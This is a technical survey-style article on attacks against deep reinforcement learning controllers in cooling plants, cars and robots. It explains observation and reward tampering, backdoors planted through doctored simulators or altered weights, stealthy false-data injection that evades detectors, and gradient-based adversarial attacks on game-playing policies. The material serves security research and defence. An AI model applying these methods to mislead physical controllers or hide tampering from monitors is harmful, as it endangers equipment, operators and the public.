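# Security risks of deep reinforcement learning in control systems that act on the physical world

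## How a learned controller works and where it can be attacked

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by letting it try actions and rewarding the results, so that it learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a deep neural network, which is a large adjustable function with many layers, chooses the actions or estimates how good they are. The method became known for playing video games and Go. Engineers have since applied it to cyber-physical systems, in which software reads sensors and drives physical equipment such as cooling plants, power networks, cars and robots. The hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes in factories and utilities are called operational technology (OT).

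A learned controller that runs equipment raises two security concerns. It may be able to do physical damage that a model which only classifies cannot. Its deep network may also expose it to attacks and kinds of failure that older controllers don't face. Assessing either concern requires a basic understanding of how the controller works.

### One loop in a cooling plant

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that a team from DeepMind, Google and the equipment firm Trane used to run two real cooling plants in large buildings. In such a plant, chillers cool water, pumps circulate it, and cooling towers outside release the heat. Every five minutes the controller reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. It then outputs 12 values, which switch equipment on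 or off and set targets, called setpoints, such as the temperature a chiller should aim for. A local building management system checks these commands and passes them to the equipment. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes the state, such as the water temperature, that the controller observes next.

A wrong setpoint changes the water, so the controller's next decision starts from a plant that its last mistake has already altered. This is the basis of the argument that errors in a loop do more harm than errors made by a model that only labels pictures of the same plant. If a neural network tags photographs of a cooling tower "fan running" or "fan stopped", a wrong tag puts a wrong entry in the log but doesn't affect the fan or the next picture.

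The contrast, though, depends more on what the network's output is connected to than on the type of network. A picture-tagger wired to a relay that cuts the power whenever the tag is "fan stopped" also acts on the plant. Some plants already have similar arrangements. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, lists small classification models that run inside industrial controllers and help keep equipment in a known safe state.

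### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical description of such a loop is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states *S* (the conditions the plant can be in), a set of actions *A*, transition probabilities *P* (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action) and a reward *R*, a number that scores each step. The policy, written π, is the learned rule that turns what the controller observes into an action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time *t* is

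$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

Here *r* is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 and five-minute steps, energy used an hour from now counts for about 28 per cent as much as energy used now. (Luo and colleagues dropped the discount and added up energy over a fixed look-ahead period, partly because facility managers found that easier to follow.)

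The reward in their plants is minus the energy used in each five-minute step. That reward alone would favour switching everything off, so the team worked with Trane and the facility managers to draw up 59 limits on the actions and 24 on the resulting measurements.

It matters a great deal for security that the controller receives only sensor readings, never the actual state. For this reason, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, starts from a *partially observable* decision process. Readings can differ from the actual state even without an attacker. Luo and colleagues found that when only one chiller was running, its outlet thermometer and the one in the shared pipe did not always agree, although they should have. They also found that the readings jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors.

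### What the network does, and what it replaces

A deep network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps.

There are two main ways to get a controller out of this. In the first, the network learns an action-value function *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. Engineers fit the network to logged experience until its predictions match what followed, and the controller then picks the action with the best prediction. The cooling controller works roughly this way. At each step it generates 100,000 permitted actions, discards those that the network predicts will break a limit, and ranks the rest by predicted energy use. It sometimes picks a less certain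 action to gather data. In the second, the network outputs the action directly, so the network is the policy. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) proposes a controller trained by proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm of this second kind, to set the water flow through four chillers that serve nine buildings at an Australian university.

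The older methods are easier to inspect. A PID controller computes its output from the present error (how far the temperature is from its target), the error accumulated so far, and the rate at which the error is changing. An engineer can read its three coefficients off a screen. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) notes that PID still dominates industrial control because it is simple to install and works acceptably across a wide range of conditions. Model-predictive control (MPC) uses an explicit model of the plant to compute the best sequence of actions over the next stretch of time, applies the first action, then repeats the calculation. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that MPC can guarantee that the plant stays within its limits if the model is right, whereas safety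 is a weakness of RL. But someone has to build and maintain the model for every building, which Luo and colleagues give as a reason for choosing RL.

Their controller replaced a "sequence of operations", a hand-written set of rules for which machines to run and at what setpoints. Lower-level control loops still tracked those setpoints. An attacker who took over the learned policy in such a plant could choose bad setpoints, but would still have to get past the local checks.

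RL can also be used without a deep network. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) describes earlier work in which RL trained a PID controller as the policy. Some of the risks remain in such a system, since a false temperature reading still causes the wrong control action and a tampered reward would still corrupt training. A deep network adds sensitivity to small, carefully chosen changes in the input, and it has many weights that nobody can check by reading them.

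### Five points of attack

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence or read a system. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) gives an early list of these points for deep RL, with five entries. Its running example is a self-driving car, but the list applies to the cooling plant with little change.

The first point of attack is the environment, which an attacker can change without touching the software. Behzadan and Munir showed in simulation that someone who rearranges obstacles on a road can steer the path of a car driven by a learned controller. In a cooled building, an attacker could prop open the loading doors on a hot afternoon. The sensors would correctly report the extra heat, and the controller would respond to conditions the attacker had created.

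In an observation attack, the attacker changes the sensor readings without changing the physical conditions they measure. If an attacker makes a chilled-water thermometer read two degrees low, the controller runs the chillers less even though the water is no colder. Most of the research literature concerns these attacks.

The reward signal is an unusual target because a controller needs it only for learning. If a power meter under-reports the consumption of one old chiller, the controller's behavior does not change at first. But the chiller now appears efficient during training, and later versions of the policy will use it more.

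The controller learns from its experience memory, a store of past observations, actions and rewards. The cooling plants produced about 300 records a day, or roughly 10,000 a month. An intruder could change one per cent of a month's records by rewriting a hundred of them between training sessions, without physical access to the pumps.

The last components are the actuators. If a valve opens only halfway when the command was to open fully, the water flow is immediately wrong. The log also pairs the command "fully open" with the effects of a half-open valve, so a controller later trained on that log learns something false about how its plant responds.

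### What deployment adds

That map describes a learning agent in the abstract. A working installation has cables, suppliers and software updates, and each adds an entry.

The cloud link is the most obvious point of attack. In 2018 Google's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* described a system in which cloud software collected readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, chose actions and sent them back to the data centre, where the local control system verified them. An attacker who controls that connection can falsify the outgoing readings or the incoming commands. CISA advises operators to push data out of the OT network so that the AI system has no standing access into it. This suits a model that gives advice, but it is harder to apply to a remote controller, whose commands have to enter the network.

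Many developers first train the controller in a simulator, often one that somebody else wrote. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that a doctored simulator can plant a backdoor without reading or changing the rewards. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. They also reproduced the result on a small real robot. This attack doesn't apply to systems trained without a simulator. The cooling team, for example, had no accurate simulator and learned from the plants themselves.

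The finished model is a file that people copy, rename and upload, and an attacker can alter it after training. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, planted a backdoor by changing the weights of a trained network, without access to its training data. They also planted one through a tampered software component used in training, which infects every model trained with it. Their tests used six Atari games, so the results demonstrate a weakness in the supply chain but do not directly show what a shield or an alarm in a real plant would catch.

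The last point of attack is the update channel. The cooling controller retrained every day on all the data collected so far, so a new model went into service every day. A site that vetted its controller only at installation would have checked only the first of these models. Suppliers may also have an update channel of their own. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work.

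### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Computer security sorts harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability, and Behzadan and Munir apply all three to learned controllers.

Confidentiality covers the reward function, the training settings and the policy itself. If these are stolen, the owner loses trade secrets and the attacker can better prepare the next attack. The model can also leak process data. CISA warns that measurements that would otherwise soon disappear can persist, in statistical form, in a model trained on them.

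Integrity means that the controller learns and acts as its designers intended, and availability means that it can do so when needed. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) compares an attack on each. False data injection corrupts the data the controller receives, and denial of service cuts that data off. How much a loss of availability matters depends on what the system can fall back on. The building management system in the cooling plants could switch back to its old rules, so disabling the learned controller there should waste some energy but do little other harm. A car at motorway speed has no equally safe fallback.

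Attacks also differ in when they happen. Attacks during training include poisoning, which is tampering with data, rewards or the training environment to corrupt what the controller learns. Attacks during operation leave the policy unchanged and either feed it misleading inputs or observe it in order to copy it. If a controller retrains daily, one attack can affect both operation and training, because a false reading on Tuesday distorts that day's decisions and then goes into Wednesday's training data. Attacks are also hard to detect because learned controllers often keep some deliberate randomness in their actions, so an odd command isn't proof that anything is wrong.

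Attackers also differ in what they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights, and can calculate which small change to the input will do the most damage. A black-box attacker doesn't know the internals, but researchers use the term for different degrees of ignorance. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, reserve it for an attacker who knows nothing about the system, and call an attacker with partial knowledge grey-box. Yet in Behzadan and Munir's early "black-box" experiments, the attacker knew the game and its reward, used them to train a substitute controller, and relied on the fact that inputs that fool one network often fool another.

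That trick is easy with an Atari game, which anyone can download, but much harder with a particular chiller plant, because the plant's own engineers had no accurate simulation of it. An attacker who steals the plant's operating records and engineering drawings is in a better position, and CISA specifically notes that such collections of data let intruders target the physical process more precisely.

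Last comes the budget, the limit on how much the attacker may change. Behzadan and Munir write it as *B* and give two examples for a controller that works from images: a maximum number of altered pixels per frame, and a maximum of one altered frame in so many. A common mathematical form requires the false observation *s̃* to stay within a distance ε of the true one:

$$\lVert \tilde{s} - s \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

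With *p* = ∞, no single reading may move by more than ε. The formula is convenient but describes some attackers poorly. Someone who has broken into one gateway can change four sensors by any amount that doesn't set off an alarm or make an operator suspicious, but can't change the other forty-six at all. A result for a given ε therefore needs translating into limits like these before it is much use for assessing a particular plant.

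### Safety is a different problem from security

In operational technology, "safety" means that nobody is hurt and nothing is broken, while "security" means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. CISA's guidance and the research on reinforcement learning both distinguish the two.

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to train controllers that avoid harm when there is no adversary. In a common formulation, each violation of a safety limit has a cost, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total cost stays below a threshold κ. Security research assumes an attacker who intends harm and picks the worst available moment for it. The two fields overlap because a sensor that has drifted and one that someone has tampered with can lead to the same bad decision, although drift is not directed at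 causing harm.

Suppose an engineer proves that a car's policy never hits the vehicle in front, because it brakes whenever the gap falls below the stopping distance. An attacker makes the sensor report a gap of 60 metres when the true gap is 15. The policy keeps going, which is the correct action for a 60-metre gap, and the car crashes. The proof is still valid, but it covers the action π(*s*) for the true state *s*, and the car took the action π(*s̃*) for the false state *s̃* while it was actually in *s*. Behzadan and Munir make this point about collisions, and it holds for any guarantee that assumes the sensor readings are correct.

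A second sensor would probably expose a false reading of forty-five metres, but much smaller falsifications can be enough. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) explain why in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They consider problems in which breaking the safety limit would earn more reward, as speeding does for a car that has to arrive quickly. They prove that the best permitted policy in such problems has an expected cost of exactly κ, the whole safety allowance, because leaving any margin would mean giving up reward. A small error in what the policy observes can therefore push it over the limit.

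They then attacked trained policies in simulation. One task rewarded a small car for running fast between two boundaries and recorded a separate penalty for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. The average penalty per run was 0.16 with true readings, but rose to 184 when a white-box attacker could shift each reading by up to 0.05. The reward also rose, from about 561 to 625, because the car was speeding, so anyone monitoring performance alone would have seen an improvement. Similarly, false readings that let the cooling plant's water run too warm would also cut the electricity bill.

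That attacker had the network's weights, but *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack on controllers whose internals the attacker could not access. Examples of a controller behaving safely gave the attacker enough information to force safety violations, and the tests included a physical mobile robot.

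A shield, a separate check that blocks unsafe actions before they reach the equipment, may not stop this attack either. If it takes its distance reading from the same falsified sensor, it will approve the same fatal action. An interlock, a fixed mechanism that stops the equipment when a limit is crossed, avoids this failure if it has its own sensor that the attacker hasn't reached.

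## Theory: why errors in a control loop can do more damage than wrong labels

A model that mislabels one photograph in a thousand will keep making mistakes at about that rate, however long it runs. A controller's error rate may not hold steady in the same way, because in a closed loop one mistake can lead to another. A run of mistakes can leave the equipment in a state from which no command can recover it. The damage may also appear long after the action that caused it. These effects are easiest to follow with numbers, in an imaginary plant simple enough to work out by hand.

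### A plant with a point of no return

Let *x* be how far the plant is from where its operators want it, and *u* the command that the controller sends. From one step to the next,

$$x' = 1.2x + u, \qquad -1 \le u \le 1$$

With no command, any deviation grows by 20 per cent a step, which makes the plant open-loop unstable. The command can push back, but only with limited strength. At *x* = 5 the strongest push exactly cancels the growth (1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5), and beyond 5 the deviation grows whatever the controller does. Well inside that limit, the rule *u* = −0.7*x*, with the command held between −1 and 1, halves small deviations at every step.

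Suppose the plant starts at its target of 0 and its sensor reads 3 too low. The controller receives −3 and pushes upward as hard as it can, and the plant drifts towards 4.2 and stays there. This is far off target, but once the sensor is correct again, the same rule brings the deviation below 1 in nine steps. If the sensor instead reads 4 too low, the plant moves through 1, 2.2, 3.64, 4.62 and 5.11, and after these five steps the controller can no longer bring it back. The plant eventually becomes unrecoverable if the bias stays above about 3.57.

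A constant bias does damage partly because it keeps pushing the actions in the same direction. If the error of 4 changed sign at every step, the pushes would partly cancel and the plant would last fifteen steps instead of five. Both a stuck sensor and an attacker produce errors that keep pushing in one direction.

The loss is also hard to see when it happens. Suppose the sensor recovers when *x* reaches 5.11, and the controller pushes back at full strength from then on. The next two values are 5.13 and 5.16, so the plant looks steady. An alarm set at 10 would go off 21 steps after the sensor recovers. Behzadan and Munir describe a similar delay in how such systems learn: a chess program may receive no reward until the game is over, whereas anyone with labelled examples can compute a classifier's accuracy immediately.

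If the growth factor were 0.8 instead of 1.2, repeating the worst command indefinitely would take *x* no further than 5, and *x* would return by itself once the wrong commands stopped. A stable plant can still break, though. If a pipe bursts at *x* = 4, eight wrong commands in a row are enough to burst it, and no later command can repair it.

Control engineers knew about these limits long before neural networks were used in control loops. In the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (1989) warned them that they were building more and more dangerous systems while paying too little attention to physical consequences. The printed text, Stein (2003), gives the general rule that if actuators have a maximum strength or speed, they cannot correct a large enough deviation of an unstable system, whatever the control law. One of Stein's examples is the X-29, a research aircraft so unstable in some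 conditions that an uncorrected pitch error would double in about 0.12 seconds. In simulation, it followed small commands normally but diverged when commands were only slightly larger than those that saturated its controls. Another example is a prototype of the Saab Gripen fighter, which crashed on landing in 1989 with no neural network or attacker involved. According to press reports that Stein relays, the hardware worked, and the fault lay in how the control laws behaved when the control surfaces could not move fast enough.

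### What a fragile network would change

We now replace the simple rule with a neural policy and assume that an attacker can flip its output to *u* = +1 at every step by shifting the reading by only 0.1.

| Step | *x* under the simple rule, reading 3 too low | *x* under the simple rule, reading 4 too low | *x* under the fragile neural policy, reading wrong by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
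| 2 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 3.20 | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 3.70 | 4.62 | 5.37 |
| 5 | 3.95 | 5.11 | 7.44 |

The neural policy loses control of the plant in four steps. Under the simple rule, a constant error of 0.1 would move the plant to 0.14 and no further.

The limit at 5 is the same in every column because it comes from the plant and its actuators. It reflects the risk of acting on the plant at all, and would exist even with a human at the controls. The fragile network reduces the constant error needed to lose control of the plant from about 3.57 to 0.1.

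The flip is quite a strong assumption. A crude thermostat-like rule that always pushes at full strength towards zero can also be flipped by a tiny error, but only when *x* is close to zero. One step later the plant is at about 1, where an error of 0.1 no longer changes the sign of the reading, so the rule pushes the plant back. For a policy to lose control of the plant, small errors must flip its action at 1, 2.2 and 3.64 as well as at 0.

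Deep networks are most sensitive to small input changes when they have many inputs, as Wu and colleagues note, and their performance can fall sharply on data unlike the training data. For example, if a controller adds up 50 readings, each with a weight of 0.7, an attacker who shifts every reading by 0.1 in the harmful direction moves the sum by 3.5. A linear controller with 50 inputs would have the same problem, so depth isn't the only cause, but engineers use deep networks when the input is a camera image with many thousands of pixels. This calculation doesn't show how often trained policies fail this way, but in experiments with games and simulated robots, small changes have often been enough to make them fail.

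### How mistakes multiply with time

The best-known theorem on accumulating errors comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings, so the theorem applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy. The system trains on situations that the expert got into, so its first mistake may put it in a situation that the expert always avoided, where it has no example to copy.

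Suppose the learner chooses wrongly with probability ε at each step, and is completely lost after the first wrong choice. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the informal calculation. The first mistake comes at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)<sup>*t*−1</sup> and spoils all the remaining steps, so over *T* steps the expected number of bad ones is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; T^2\varepsilon$$

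At an error rate of ε = 0.001, a labeller would average 0.29 mistakes over 288 steps, which is one day of decisions at five-minute intervals, while the controller would average 38 bad steps. Over two days, the labeller's average doubles and the controller's rises to 138.

The quadratic growth depends on the assumption that the learner is "completely lost" after a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm that the cost grows with the square of *T* for some tasks, but they also prove a much milder bound for tasks that allow recovery. Let *k* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and measure ε in the situations that the learner itself gets into. The extra cost is then at most *kT*ε. If no mistake adds more than three steps'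 worth of cost, the extra cost for the day is below one.

The main objection to the claim that errors in a loop are more dangerous than wrong labels is that feedback also corrects errors. Thermostats and autopilots cope with gusts, worn valves and noisy sensors because each new reading gives them a chance to correct the last mistake, which a photo-tagger never gets. In the imaginary plant, *k* is small near *x* = 0, where the simple rule halves every deviation, but near *x* = 5 a single wrong push can lose all the remaining time. The objection holds as long as the plant stays well inside its limits and the readings are roughly accurate.

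A reinforcement learner that trains by acting has an advantage over a plain imitator because it practises in the situations its own actions lead to. DAgger, an algorithm by Ross and colleagues, gives imitators similar practice. It lets the learner act, records the situations it gets into, and trains it on what the expert would have done there. But a reinforcement learner practises only on the mistakes it makes in training, and an attacker can cause different ones.

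*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when a machine takes continuous commands, such as a motor torque or a valve opening, an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even if the physical system is stable by itself and the expert behaves smoothly. The proof relies on two systems that the learner can't tell apart using the recorded data. A smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert well enough on that data will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a system, sending no command worked better in the long run than any of the learned policies.

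The theorem covers offline reinforcement learning, which trains on an expert's recordings without acting, but not learners that interact with the plant. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that policies that committed to several actions at a time did better in the simulation, and that recordings of a wide enough spread of situations remove the exponential growth in error, even in an unstable system that the expert keeps under control. Without some such condition on the data, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid that growth in unstable systems.

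### The best attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem

The mistakes in these theorems come from imperfect learning, whereas an attacker chooses which mistakes the system makes. Demontis and colleagues trace attacks on reinforcement learning back to older attacks on classifiers, which look for one altered input that produces one wrong output. In a control loop, the attacker can plan a sequence of altered inputs.

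*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a mathematical model of this situation, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process by giving each state *s* a set *B*(*s*) of false readings that an attacker may substitute. The attacker is a function ν that picks one of them. The controller draws its action from π(*a* | ν(*s*)), while the plant's next state depends on that action and the true state *s*. In the imaginary plant with an error budget of 0.1, *B*(*x*) contains every reading between *x* − 0.1 and *x* + 0.1.

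Once the policy is fixed, finding the best attack is a decision problem of the same kind. The policy and the plant together form the attacker's environment. The attacker's action is the false reading, the next state depends on how the controller responds, and the attacker's reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. Solving this problem gives the strongest possible attack within *B*. The optimal attacker will accept a harmless step now if it leads towards *x* = 5, whereas an attacker who planned only one step ahead would look for the reading that does the most immediate harm.

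In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the same team (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trained attackers this way with ordinary deep reinforcement learning. Such an attacker never needs the policy's weights, but it must run the policy repeatedly while it learns. This is easy in a simulator but would be slow and conspicuous in a working plant.

How much can the best attack cost? Let *V* be the expected return with true readings and *Ṽ* the expected return under the worst attacker. The 2020 paper contains a proof that

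$$\max_{s}\,\bigl[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\bigr] \;\le\; \alpha \,\max_{s}\,\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\bigr)$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|$$

The total variation distance, *D*<sub>TV</sub>, measures how much a false reading changes the probabilities of the controller's actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that acts almost the same way for every reading in *B*(*s*) can therefore lose only a little.

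The constant α is larger for a control loop than for labeling because it grows with γ, which sets how much future rewards count. When a model labels unrelated pictures, only the immediate reward counts, so γ = 0. If no reward is larger than 1, α is 2 at γ = 0, 182 at γ = 0.9 and 19,802 at γ = 0.99.

Those figures are loose upper limits. If no reward is larger than 1 in size, the return lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so no attack could lower it by more than 20 at γ = 0.9 or 200 at γ = 0.99. The theorem gives a tighter limit only when false readings change the action probabilities by less than about 0.11 at γ = 0.9, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. For a deterministic policy, *D*<sub>TV</sub> is 1 whenever the action changes at all. The rule *u* = −0.7*x* therefore gets the worst possible score, even though an error of 0.1 barely disturbs its plant. The theorem is a good argument for policies that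 react little to small changes, but it doesn't predict how much damage a given attack will do.

This mathematics also applies to policies that don't use a neural network. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues computed an exact optimal policy for a small grid with a target and several traps. They then let an attacker misreport the agent's position by one square. The agent had easily reached the target before, but now it repeatedly ran into a trap. They call this an intrinsic weakness of the policy, to distinguish it from errors in the network that represents a policy. A policy that remembered past observations could be made robust to the same attacker.

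The 2020 paper has an even smaller example, with three states, in which the policy that is best without an attacker earns no reward under attack. A policy that picks actions at random still earns some reward, because its actions don't depend on the readings that the attacker falsifies. Zhang and colleagues also proved that under the worst attacker there may be no policy that is best from every starting state, so a designer may have to decide which states matter most.

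### Classical controllers fall to false data too

Security researchers studied false readings in control systems well before they turned to learned policies. In a false data injection attack, the attacker supplies sensor values that mislead the system without setting off its fault detector. Liu, Ning and Reiter presented such attacks in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. Their target was the software that estimates a power grid's condition from its meter readings. The usual check for bad measurements misses the false values if together they match a possible condition of the grid.

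In *False data injection attacks in control systems*, Mo and Sinopoli (2010) extended the idea to closed loops. They studied a standard controller that combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy readings, with a linear rule that acts on the estimate. They derived the exact condition under which an attacker can destabilise the plant without triggering the detector. The plant has to be unstable without control, and the attacker has to control every sensor in which the unstable motion shows up.

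The imaginary plant makes the reason clear. Let the attacker subtract an amount *a* from the true reading, starting at *a* = 0.1 and increasing it by 20 per cent a step, the rate at which the plant itself diverges. The controller receives *z* = *x* − *a* and applies the simple rule to it. The next reading is

$$z' = (1.2x - 0.7z) - 1.2a = 0.5z$$

which is exactly how the readings of a healthy plant settle down. Meanwhile the true deviation grows along with *a*, and passes 5 at step 22. The only visible trace is the initial error of 0.1, and ordinary sensor noise could hide that. In a stable plant with a factor of 0.8, a false signal that followed the plant's own motion would shrink to nothing.

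This considerably narrows the gap between the simple rule and the fragile network, since an attack that begins with an error of 0.1 defeats both. The remaining difference still matters to a defender. To defeat the simple rule, the attacker needs 22 steps and a good model of the plant, and the false reading has to grow to 4.6 before the plant is lost. An independent second sensor would expose an error that large. Defeating the fragile network takes only four steps, and the error never exceeds 0.1.

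Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, generalised the result to nonlinear plants and a very broad class of controllers. They also used a stricter definition of stealth, under which no detector can do better than a random guess. Such attacks exist when the plant is unstable by itself and the controller makes the loop strongly stable. In their main result, the attacker has complete knowledge of the plant and its current state and can falsify every sensor. For linear plants, the attacker needs to know only how the plant moves and how its state maps to the sensor readings.

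Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) applied similar reasoning to deep networks that process camera images in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*. In one example, a car uses a camera to stay in its lane, and an attacker replaces the images with a sequence that conveys a false position. The damage depends on how quickly the plant diverges without control. In nonlinear plants, good control makes the attack harder to detect, because a loop that settles quickly also quickly hides the attacker's small initial error.

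### Acting or advising

Khazraei and colleagues' analysis covers several kinds of controller. In some, a network trained by imitation or deep reinforcement learning turns images directly into commands. In others, a network trained on labelled images estimates the car's position for a classical controller. The conditions for a successful attack concern the plant, the stability of the loop and the attacker's knowledge, but not the training method.

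The claim that reinforcement learning as such is more dangerous than classification is open to question. Behzadan and Munir support it with a formal argument that any supervised learning problem can be rewritten as a reinforcement learning problem, but not the reverse, so deep reinforcement learning inherits every security problem of supervised learning and adds its own. In image classification, for example, the picture becomes the state, the label becomes the action, a correct label earns a reward of 1, and the next picture arrives regardless of the answer.

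This is a fair statement about classes of problems, but it doesn't settle which system can do more damage, because the larger class contains chess programs, which can't hurt anyone, as well as aircraft. Control can also be turned into classification when an expert is available to copy. Ross and Bagnell's method does this by using the expert's actions as the labels, but this introduces the factor of *T*² in the error. The controller in their theorem is a classifier, and its errors accumulate because it is used in a loop.

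A network that triggers a car's brakes whenever it labels an image "pedestrian" acts on the physical world, even though it has never received a reward. A reinforcement learning system that only suggests setpoints to an operator can't move a valve, and it is safer to the extent that the operator really checks its suggestions. The estimation software that Liu, Ning and Reiter attacked also only informs grid operators, but an attack may lead them to act on false information about the network.

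The theory therefore suggests that the risk depends more on whether a system acts or only advises than on whether it uses reinforcement learning or classification. When a system acts, the damage a wrong action can do depends largely on the physics of the plant: whether deviations grow by themselves, how strong the actuators are, and whether a deviation breaks anything. A deep network can add to that risk, however it was trained, by letting smaller errors do the same damage.

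Reinforcement learning still deserves separate attention for two practical reasons. Engineers choose it for problems in which actions have lasting consequences, so the trained systems tend to be used in control loops. Systems that keep learning after deployment also expose their rewards and stored experience to attack.

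## Attacks on trained policies in games and simulated robots

The imaginary plant example assumed a network so fragile that an error of 0.1 in the reading flipped its command at every step. Since 2017, researchers have tested how close trained policies come to this fragility. They train a policy, freeze its weights, and then interfere with it while it plays a game or controls a simulated robot. They don't tamper with the training, so these attacks don't include backdoors or poisoned data.

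### False observations

The earliest of these attacks came from research on image classifiers. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had devised the fast gradient sign method in 2014 to make such classifiers give wrong labels. It exploits the same effect as the 50 slightly shifted readings in the earlier calculation. If a network were a simple weighted sum, an attacker who may change each input by at most ε should shift every input by the full ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. A deep network is more complicated, but close to any one input it behaves roughly like a weighted sum, and its gradient takes the place of the weights. The method computes

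$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

and adds η to the input *x*. Here θ stands for the network's weights and *J* for the loss, which measures how far the output is from the right answer *y*.

Unlike a labelled photograph, a video game frame doesn't come with a right answer. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) therefore assumes that the policy plays well and treats the action it ranks highest as the right answer. The attack makes that action less likely, using only one gradient calculation per frame. It doesn't search for the most harmful alternative or plan ahead.

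"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" reports attacks on policies trained with three algorithms to play four Atari games. Each policy received the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. That makes 28,224 inputs, and this large number is much of the reason the policies are vulnerable. If a weighted sum has that many inputs and weights of equal size, shifting every input in the harmful direction moves the output 168 times (the square root of 28,224) as far as random shifts of the same size typically do. A policy can therefore do well in tests with random noise and still fail under attack.

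An attacker who knew the policy's weights often cut the average score by half or more by changing each brightness value by 0.001. The attack is slightly artificial, because saving the altered frame as an ordinary image would erase the change. Such a file stores brightness in 256 levels, and the gap between levels is about four times the size of the change. The attacker therefore has to alter the numbers inside the software, after it has read the image.

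Huang and colleagues also tested attacks that concentrated the same total change in a few pixels. At ε = 0.001, that total could turn about 28 of the 28,224 pixel values from black to white, and for a given ε this version did the most harm. In one frame of Pong, the best such change drew a fake ball below the real one. A change like that could still show up in a camera's image. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) suggests that someone attacking a physical system might use a laser pointer to light up particular spots.

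Huang and colleagues tested attacks that don't require access to the target's weights. They trained other policies for the same game, used those policies to compute the changes, and applied the changes to the target. A substitute trained with the same algorithm worked less well than the target's own weights, and one trained with a different algorithm usually worked less well still. For most games, though, attacks computed on even the least similar substitutes lowered the target's score significantly, especially when the attacker could make larger changes.

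Behzadan and Munir measured this transfer. They took 100 observations from the stored experience of a network that was learning Pong, and altered each to make the network choose a randomly picked wrong action. More than 70 per cent of the alterations also affected a second network. The conditions favoured the attacker because the second network had a similar architecture and had learned from the same stored experience, which an outsider would not normally have. The figure is for single decisions rather than lost games. Their main attack uses such alterations to corrupt a policy while it is still learning.

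Altering every frame is conspicuous, and most of the effort is wasted. In Pong, a wrong move costs a point when the ball is about to reach the paddle, but hardly matters when the ball is far away. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had the attacker choose its moments by computing

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s)$$

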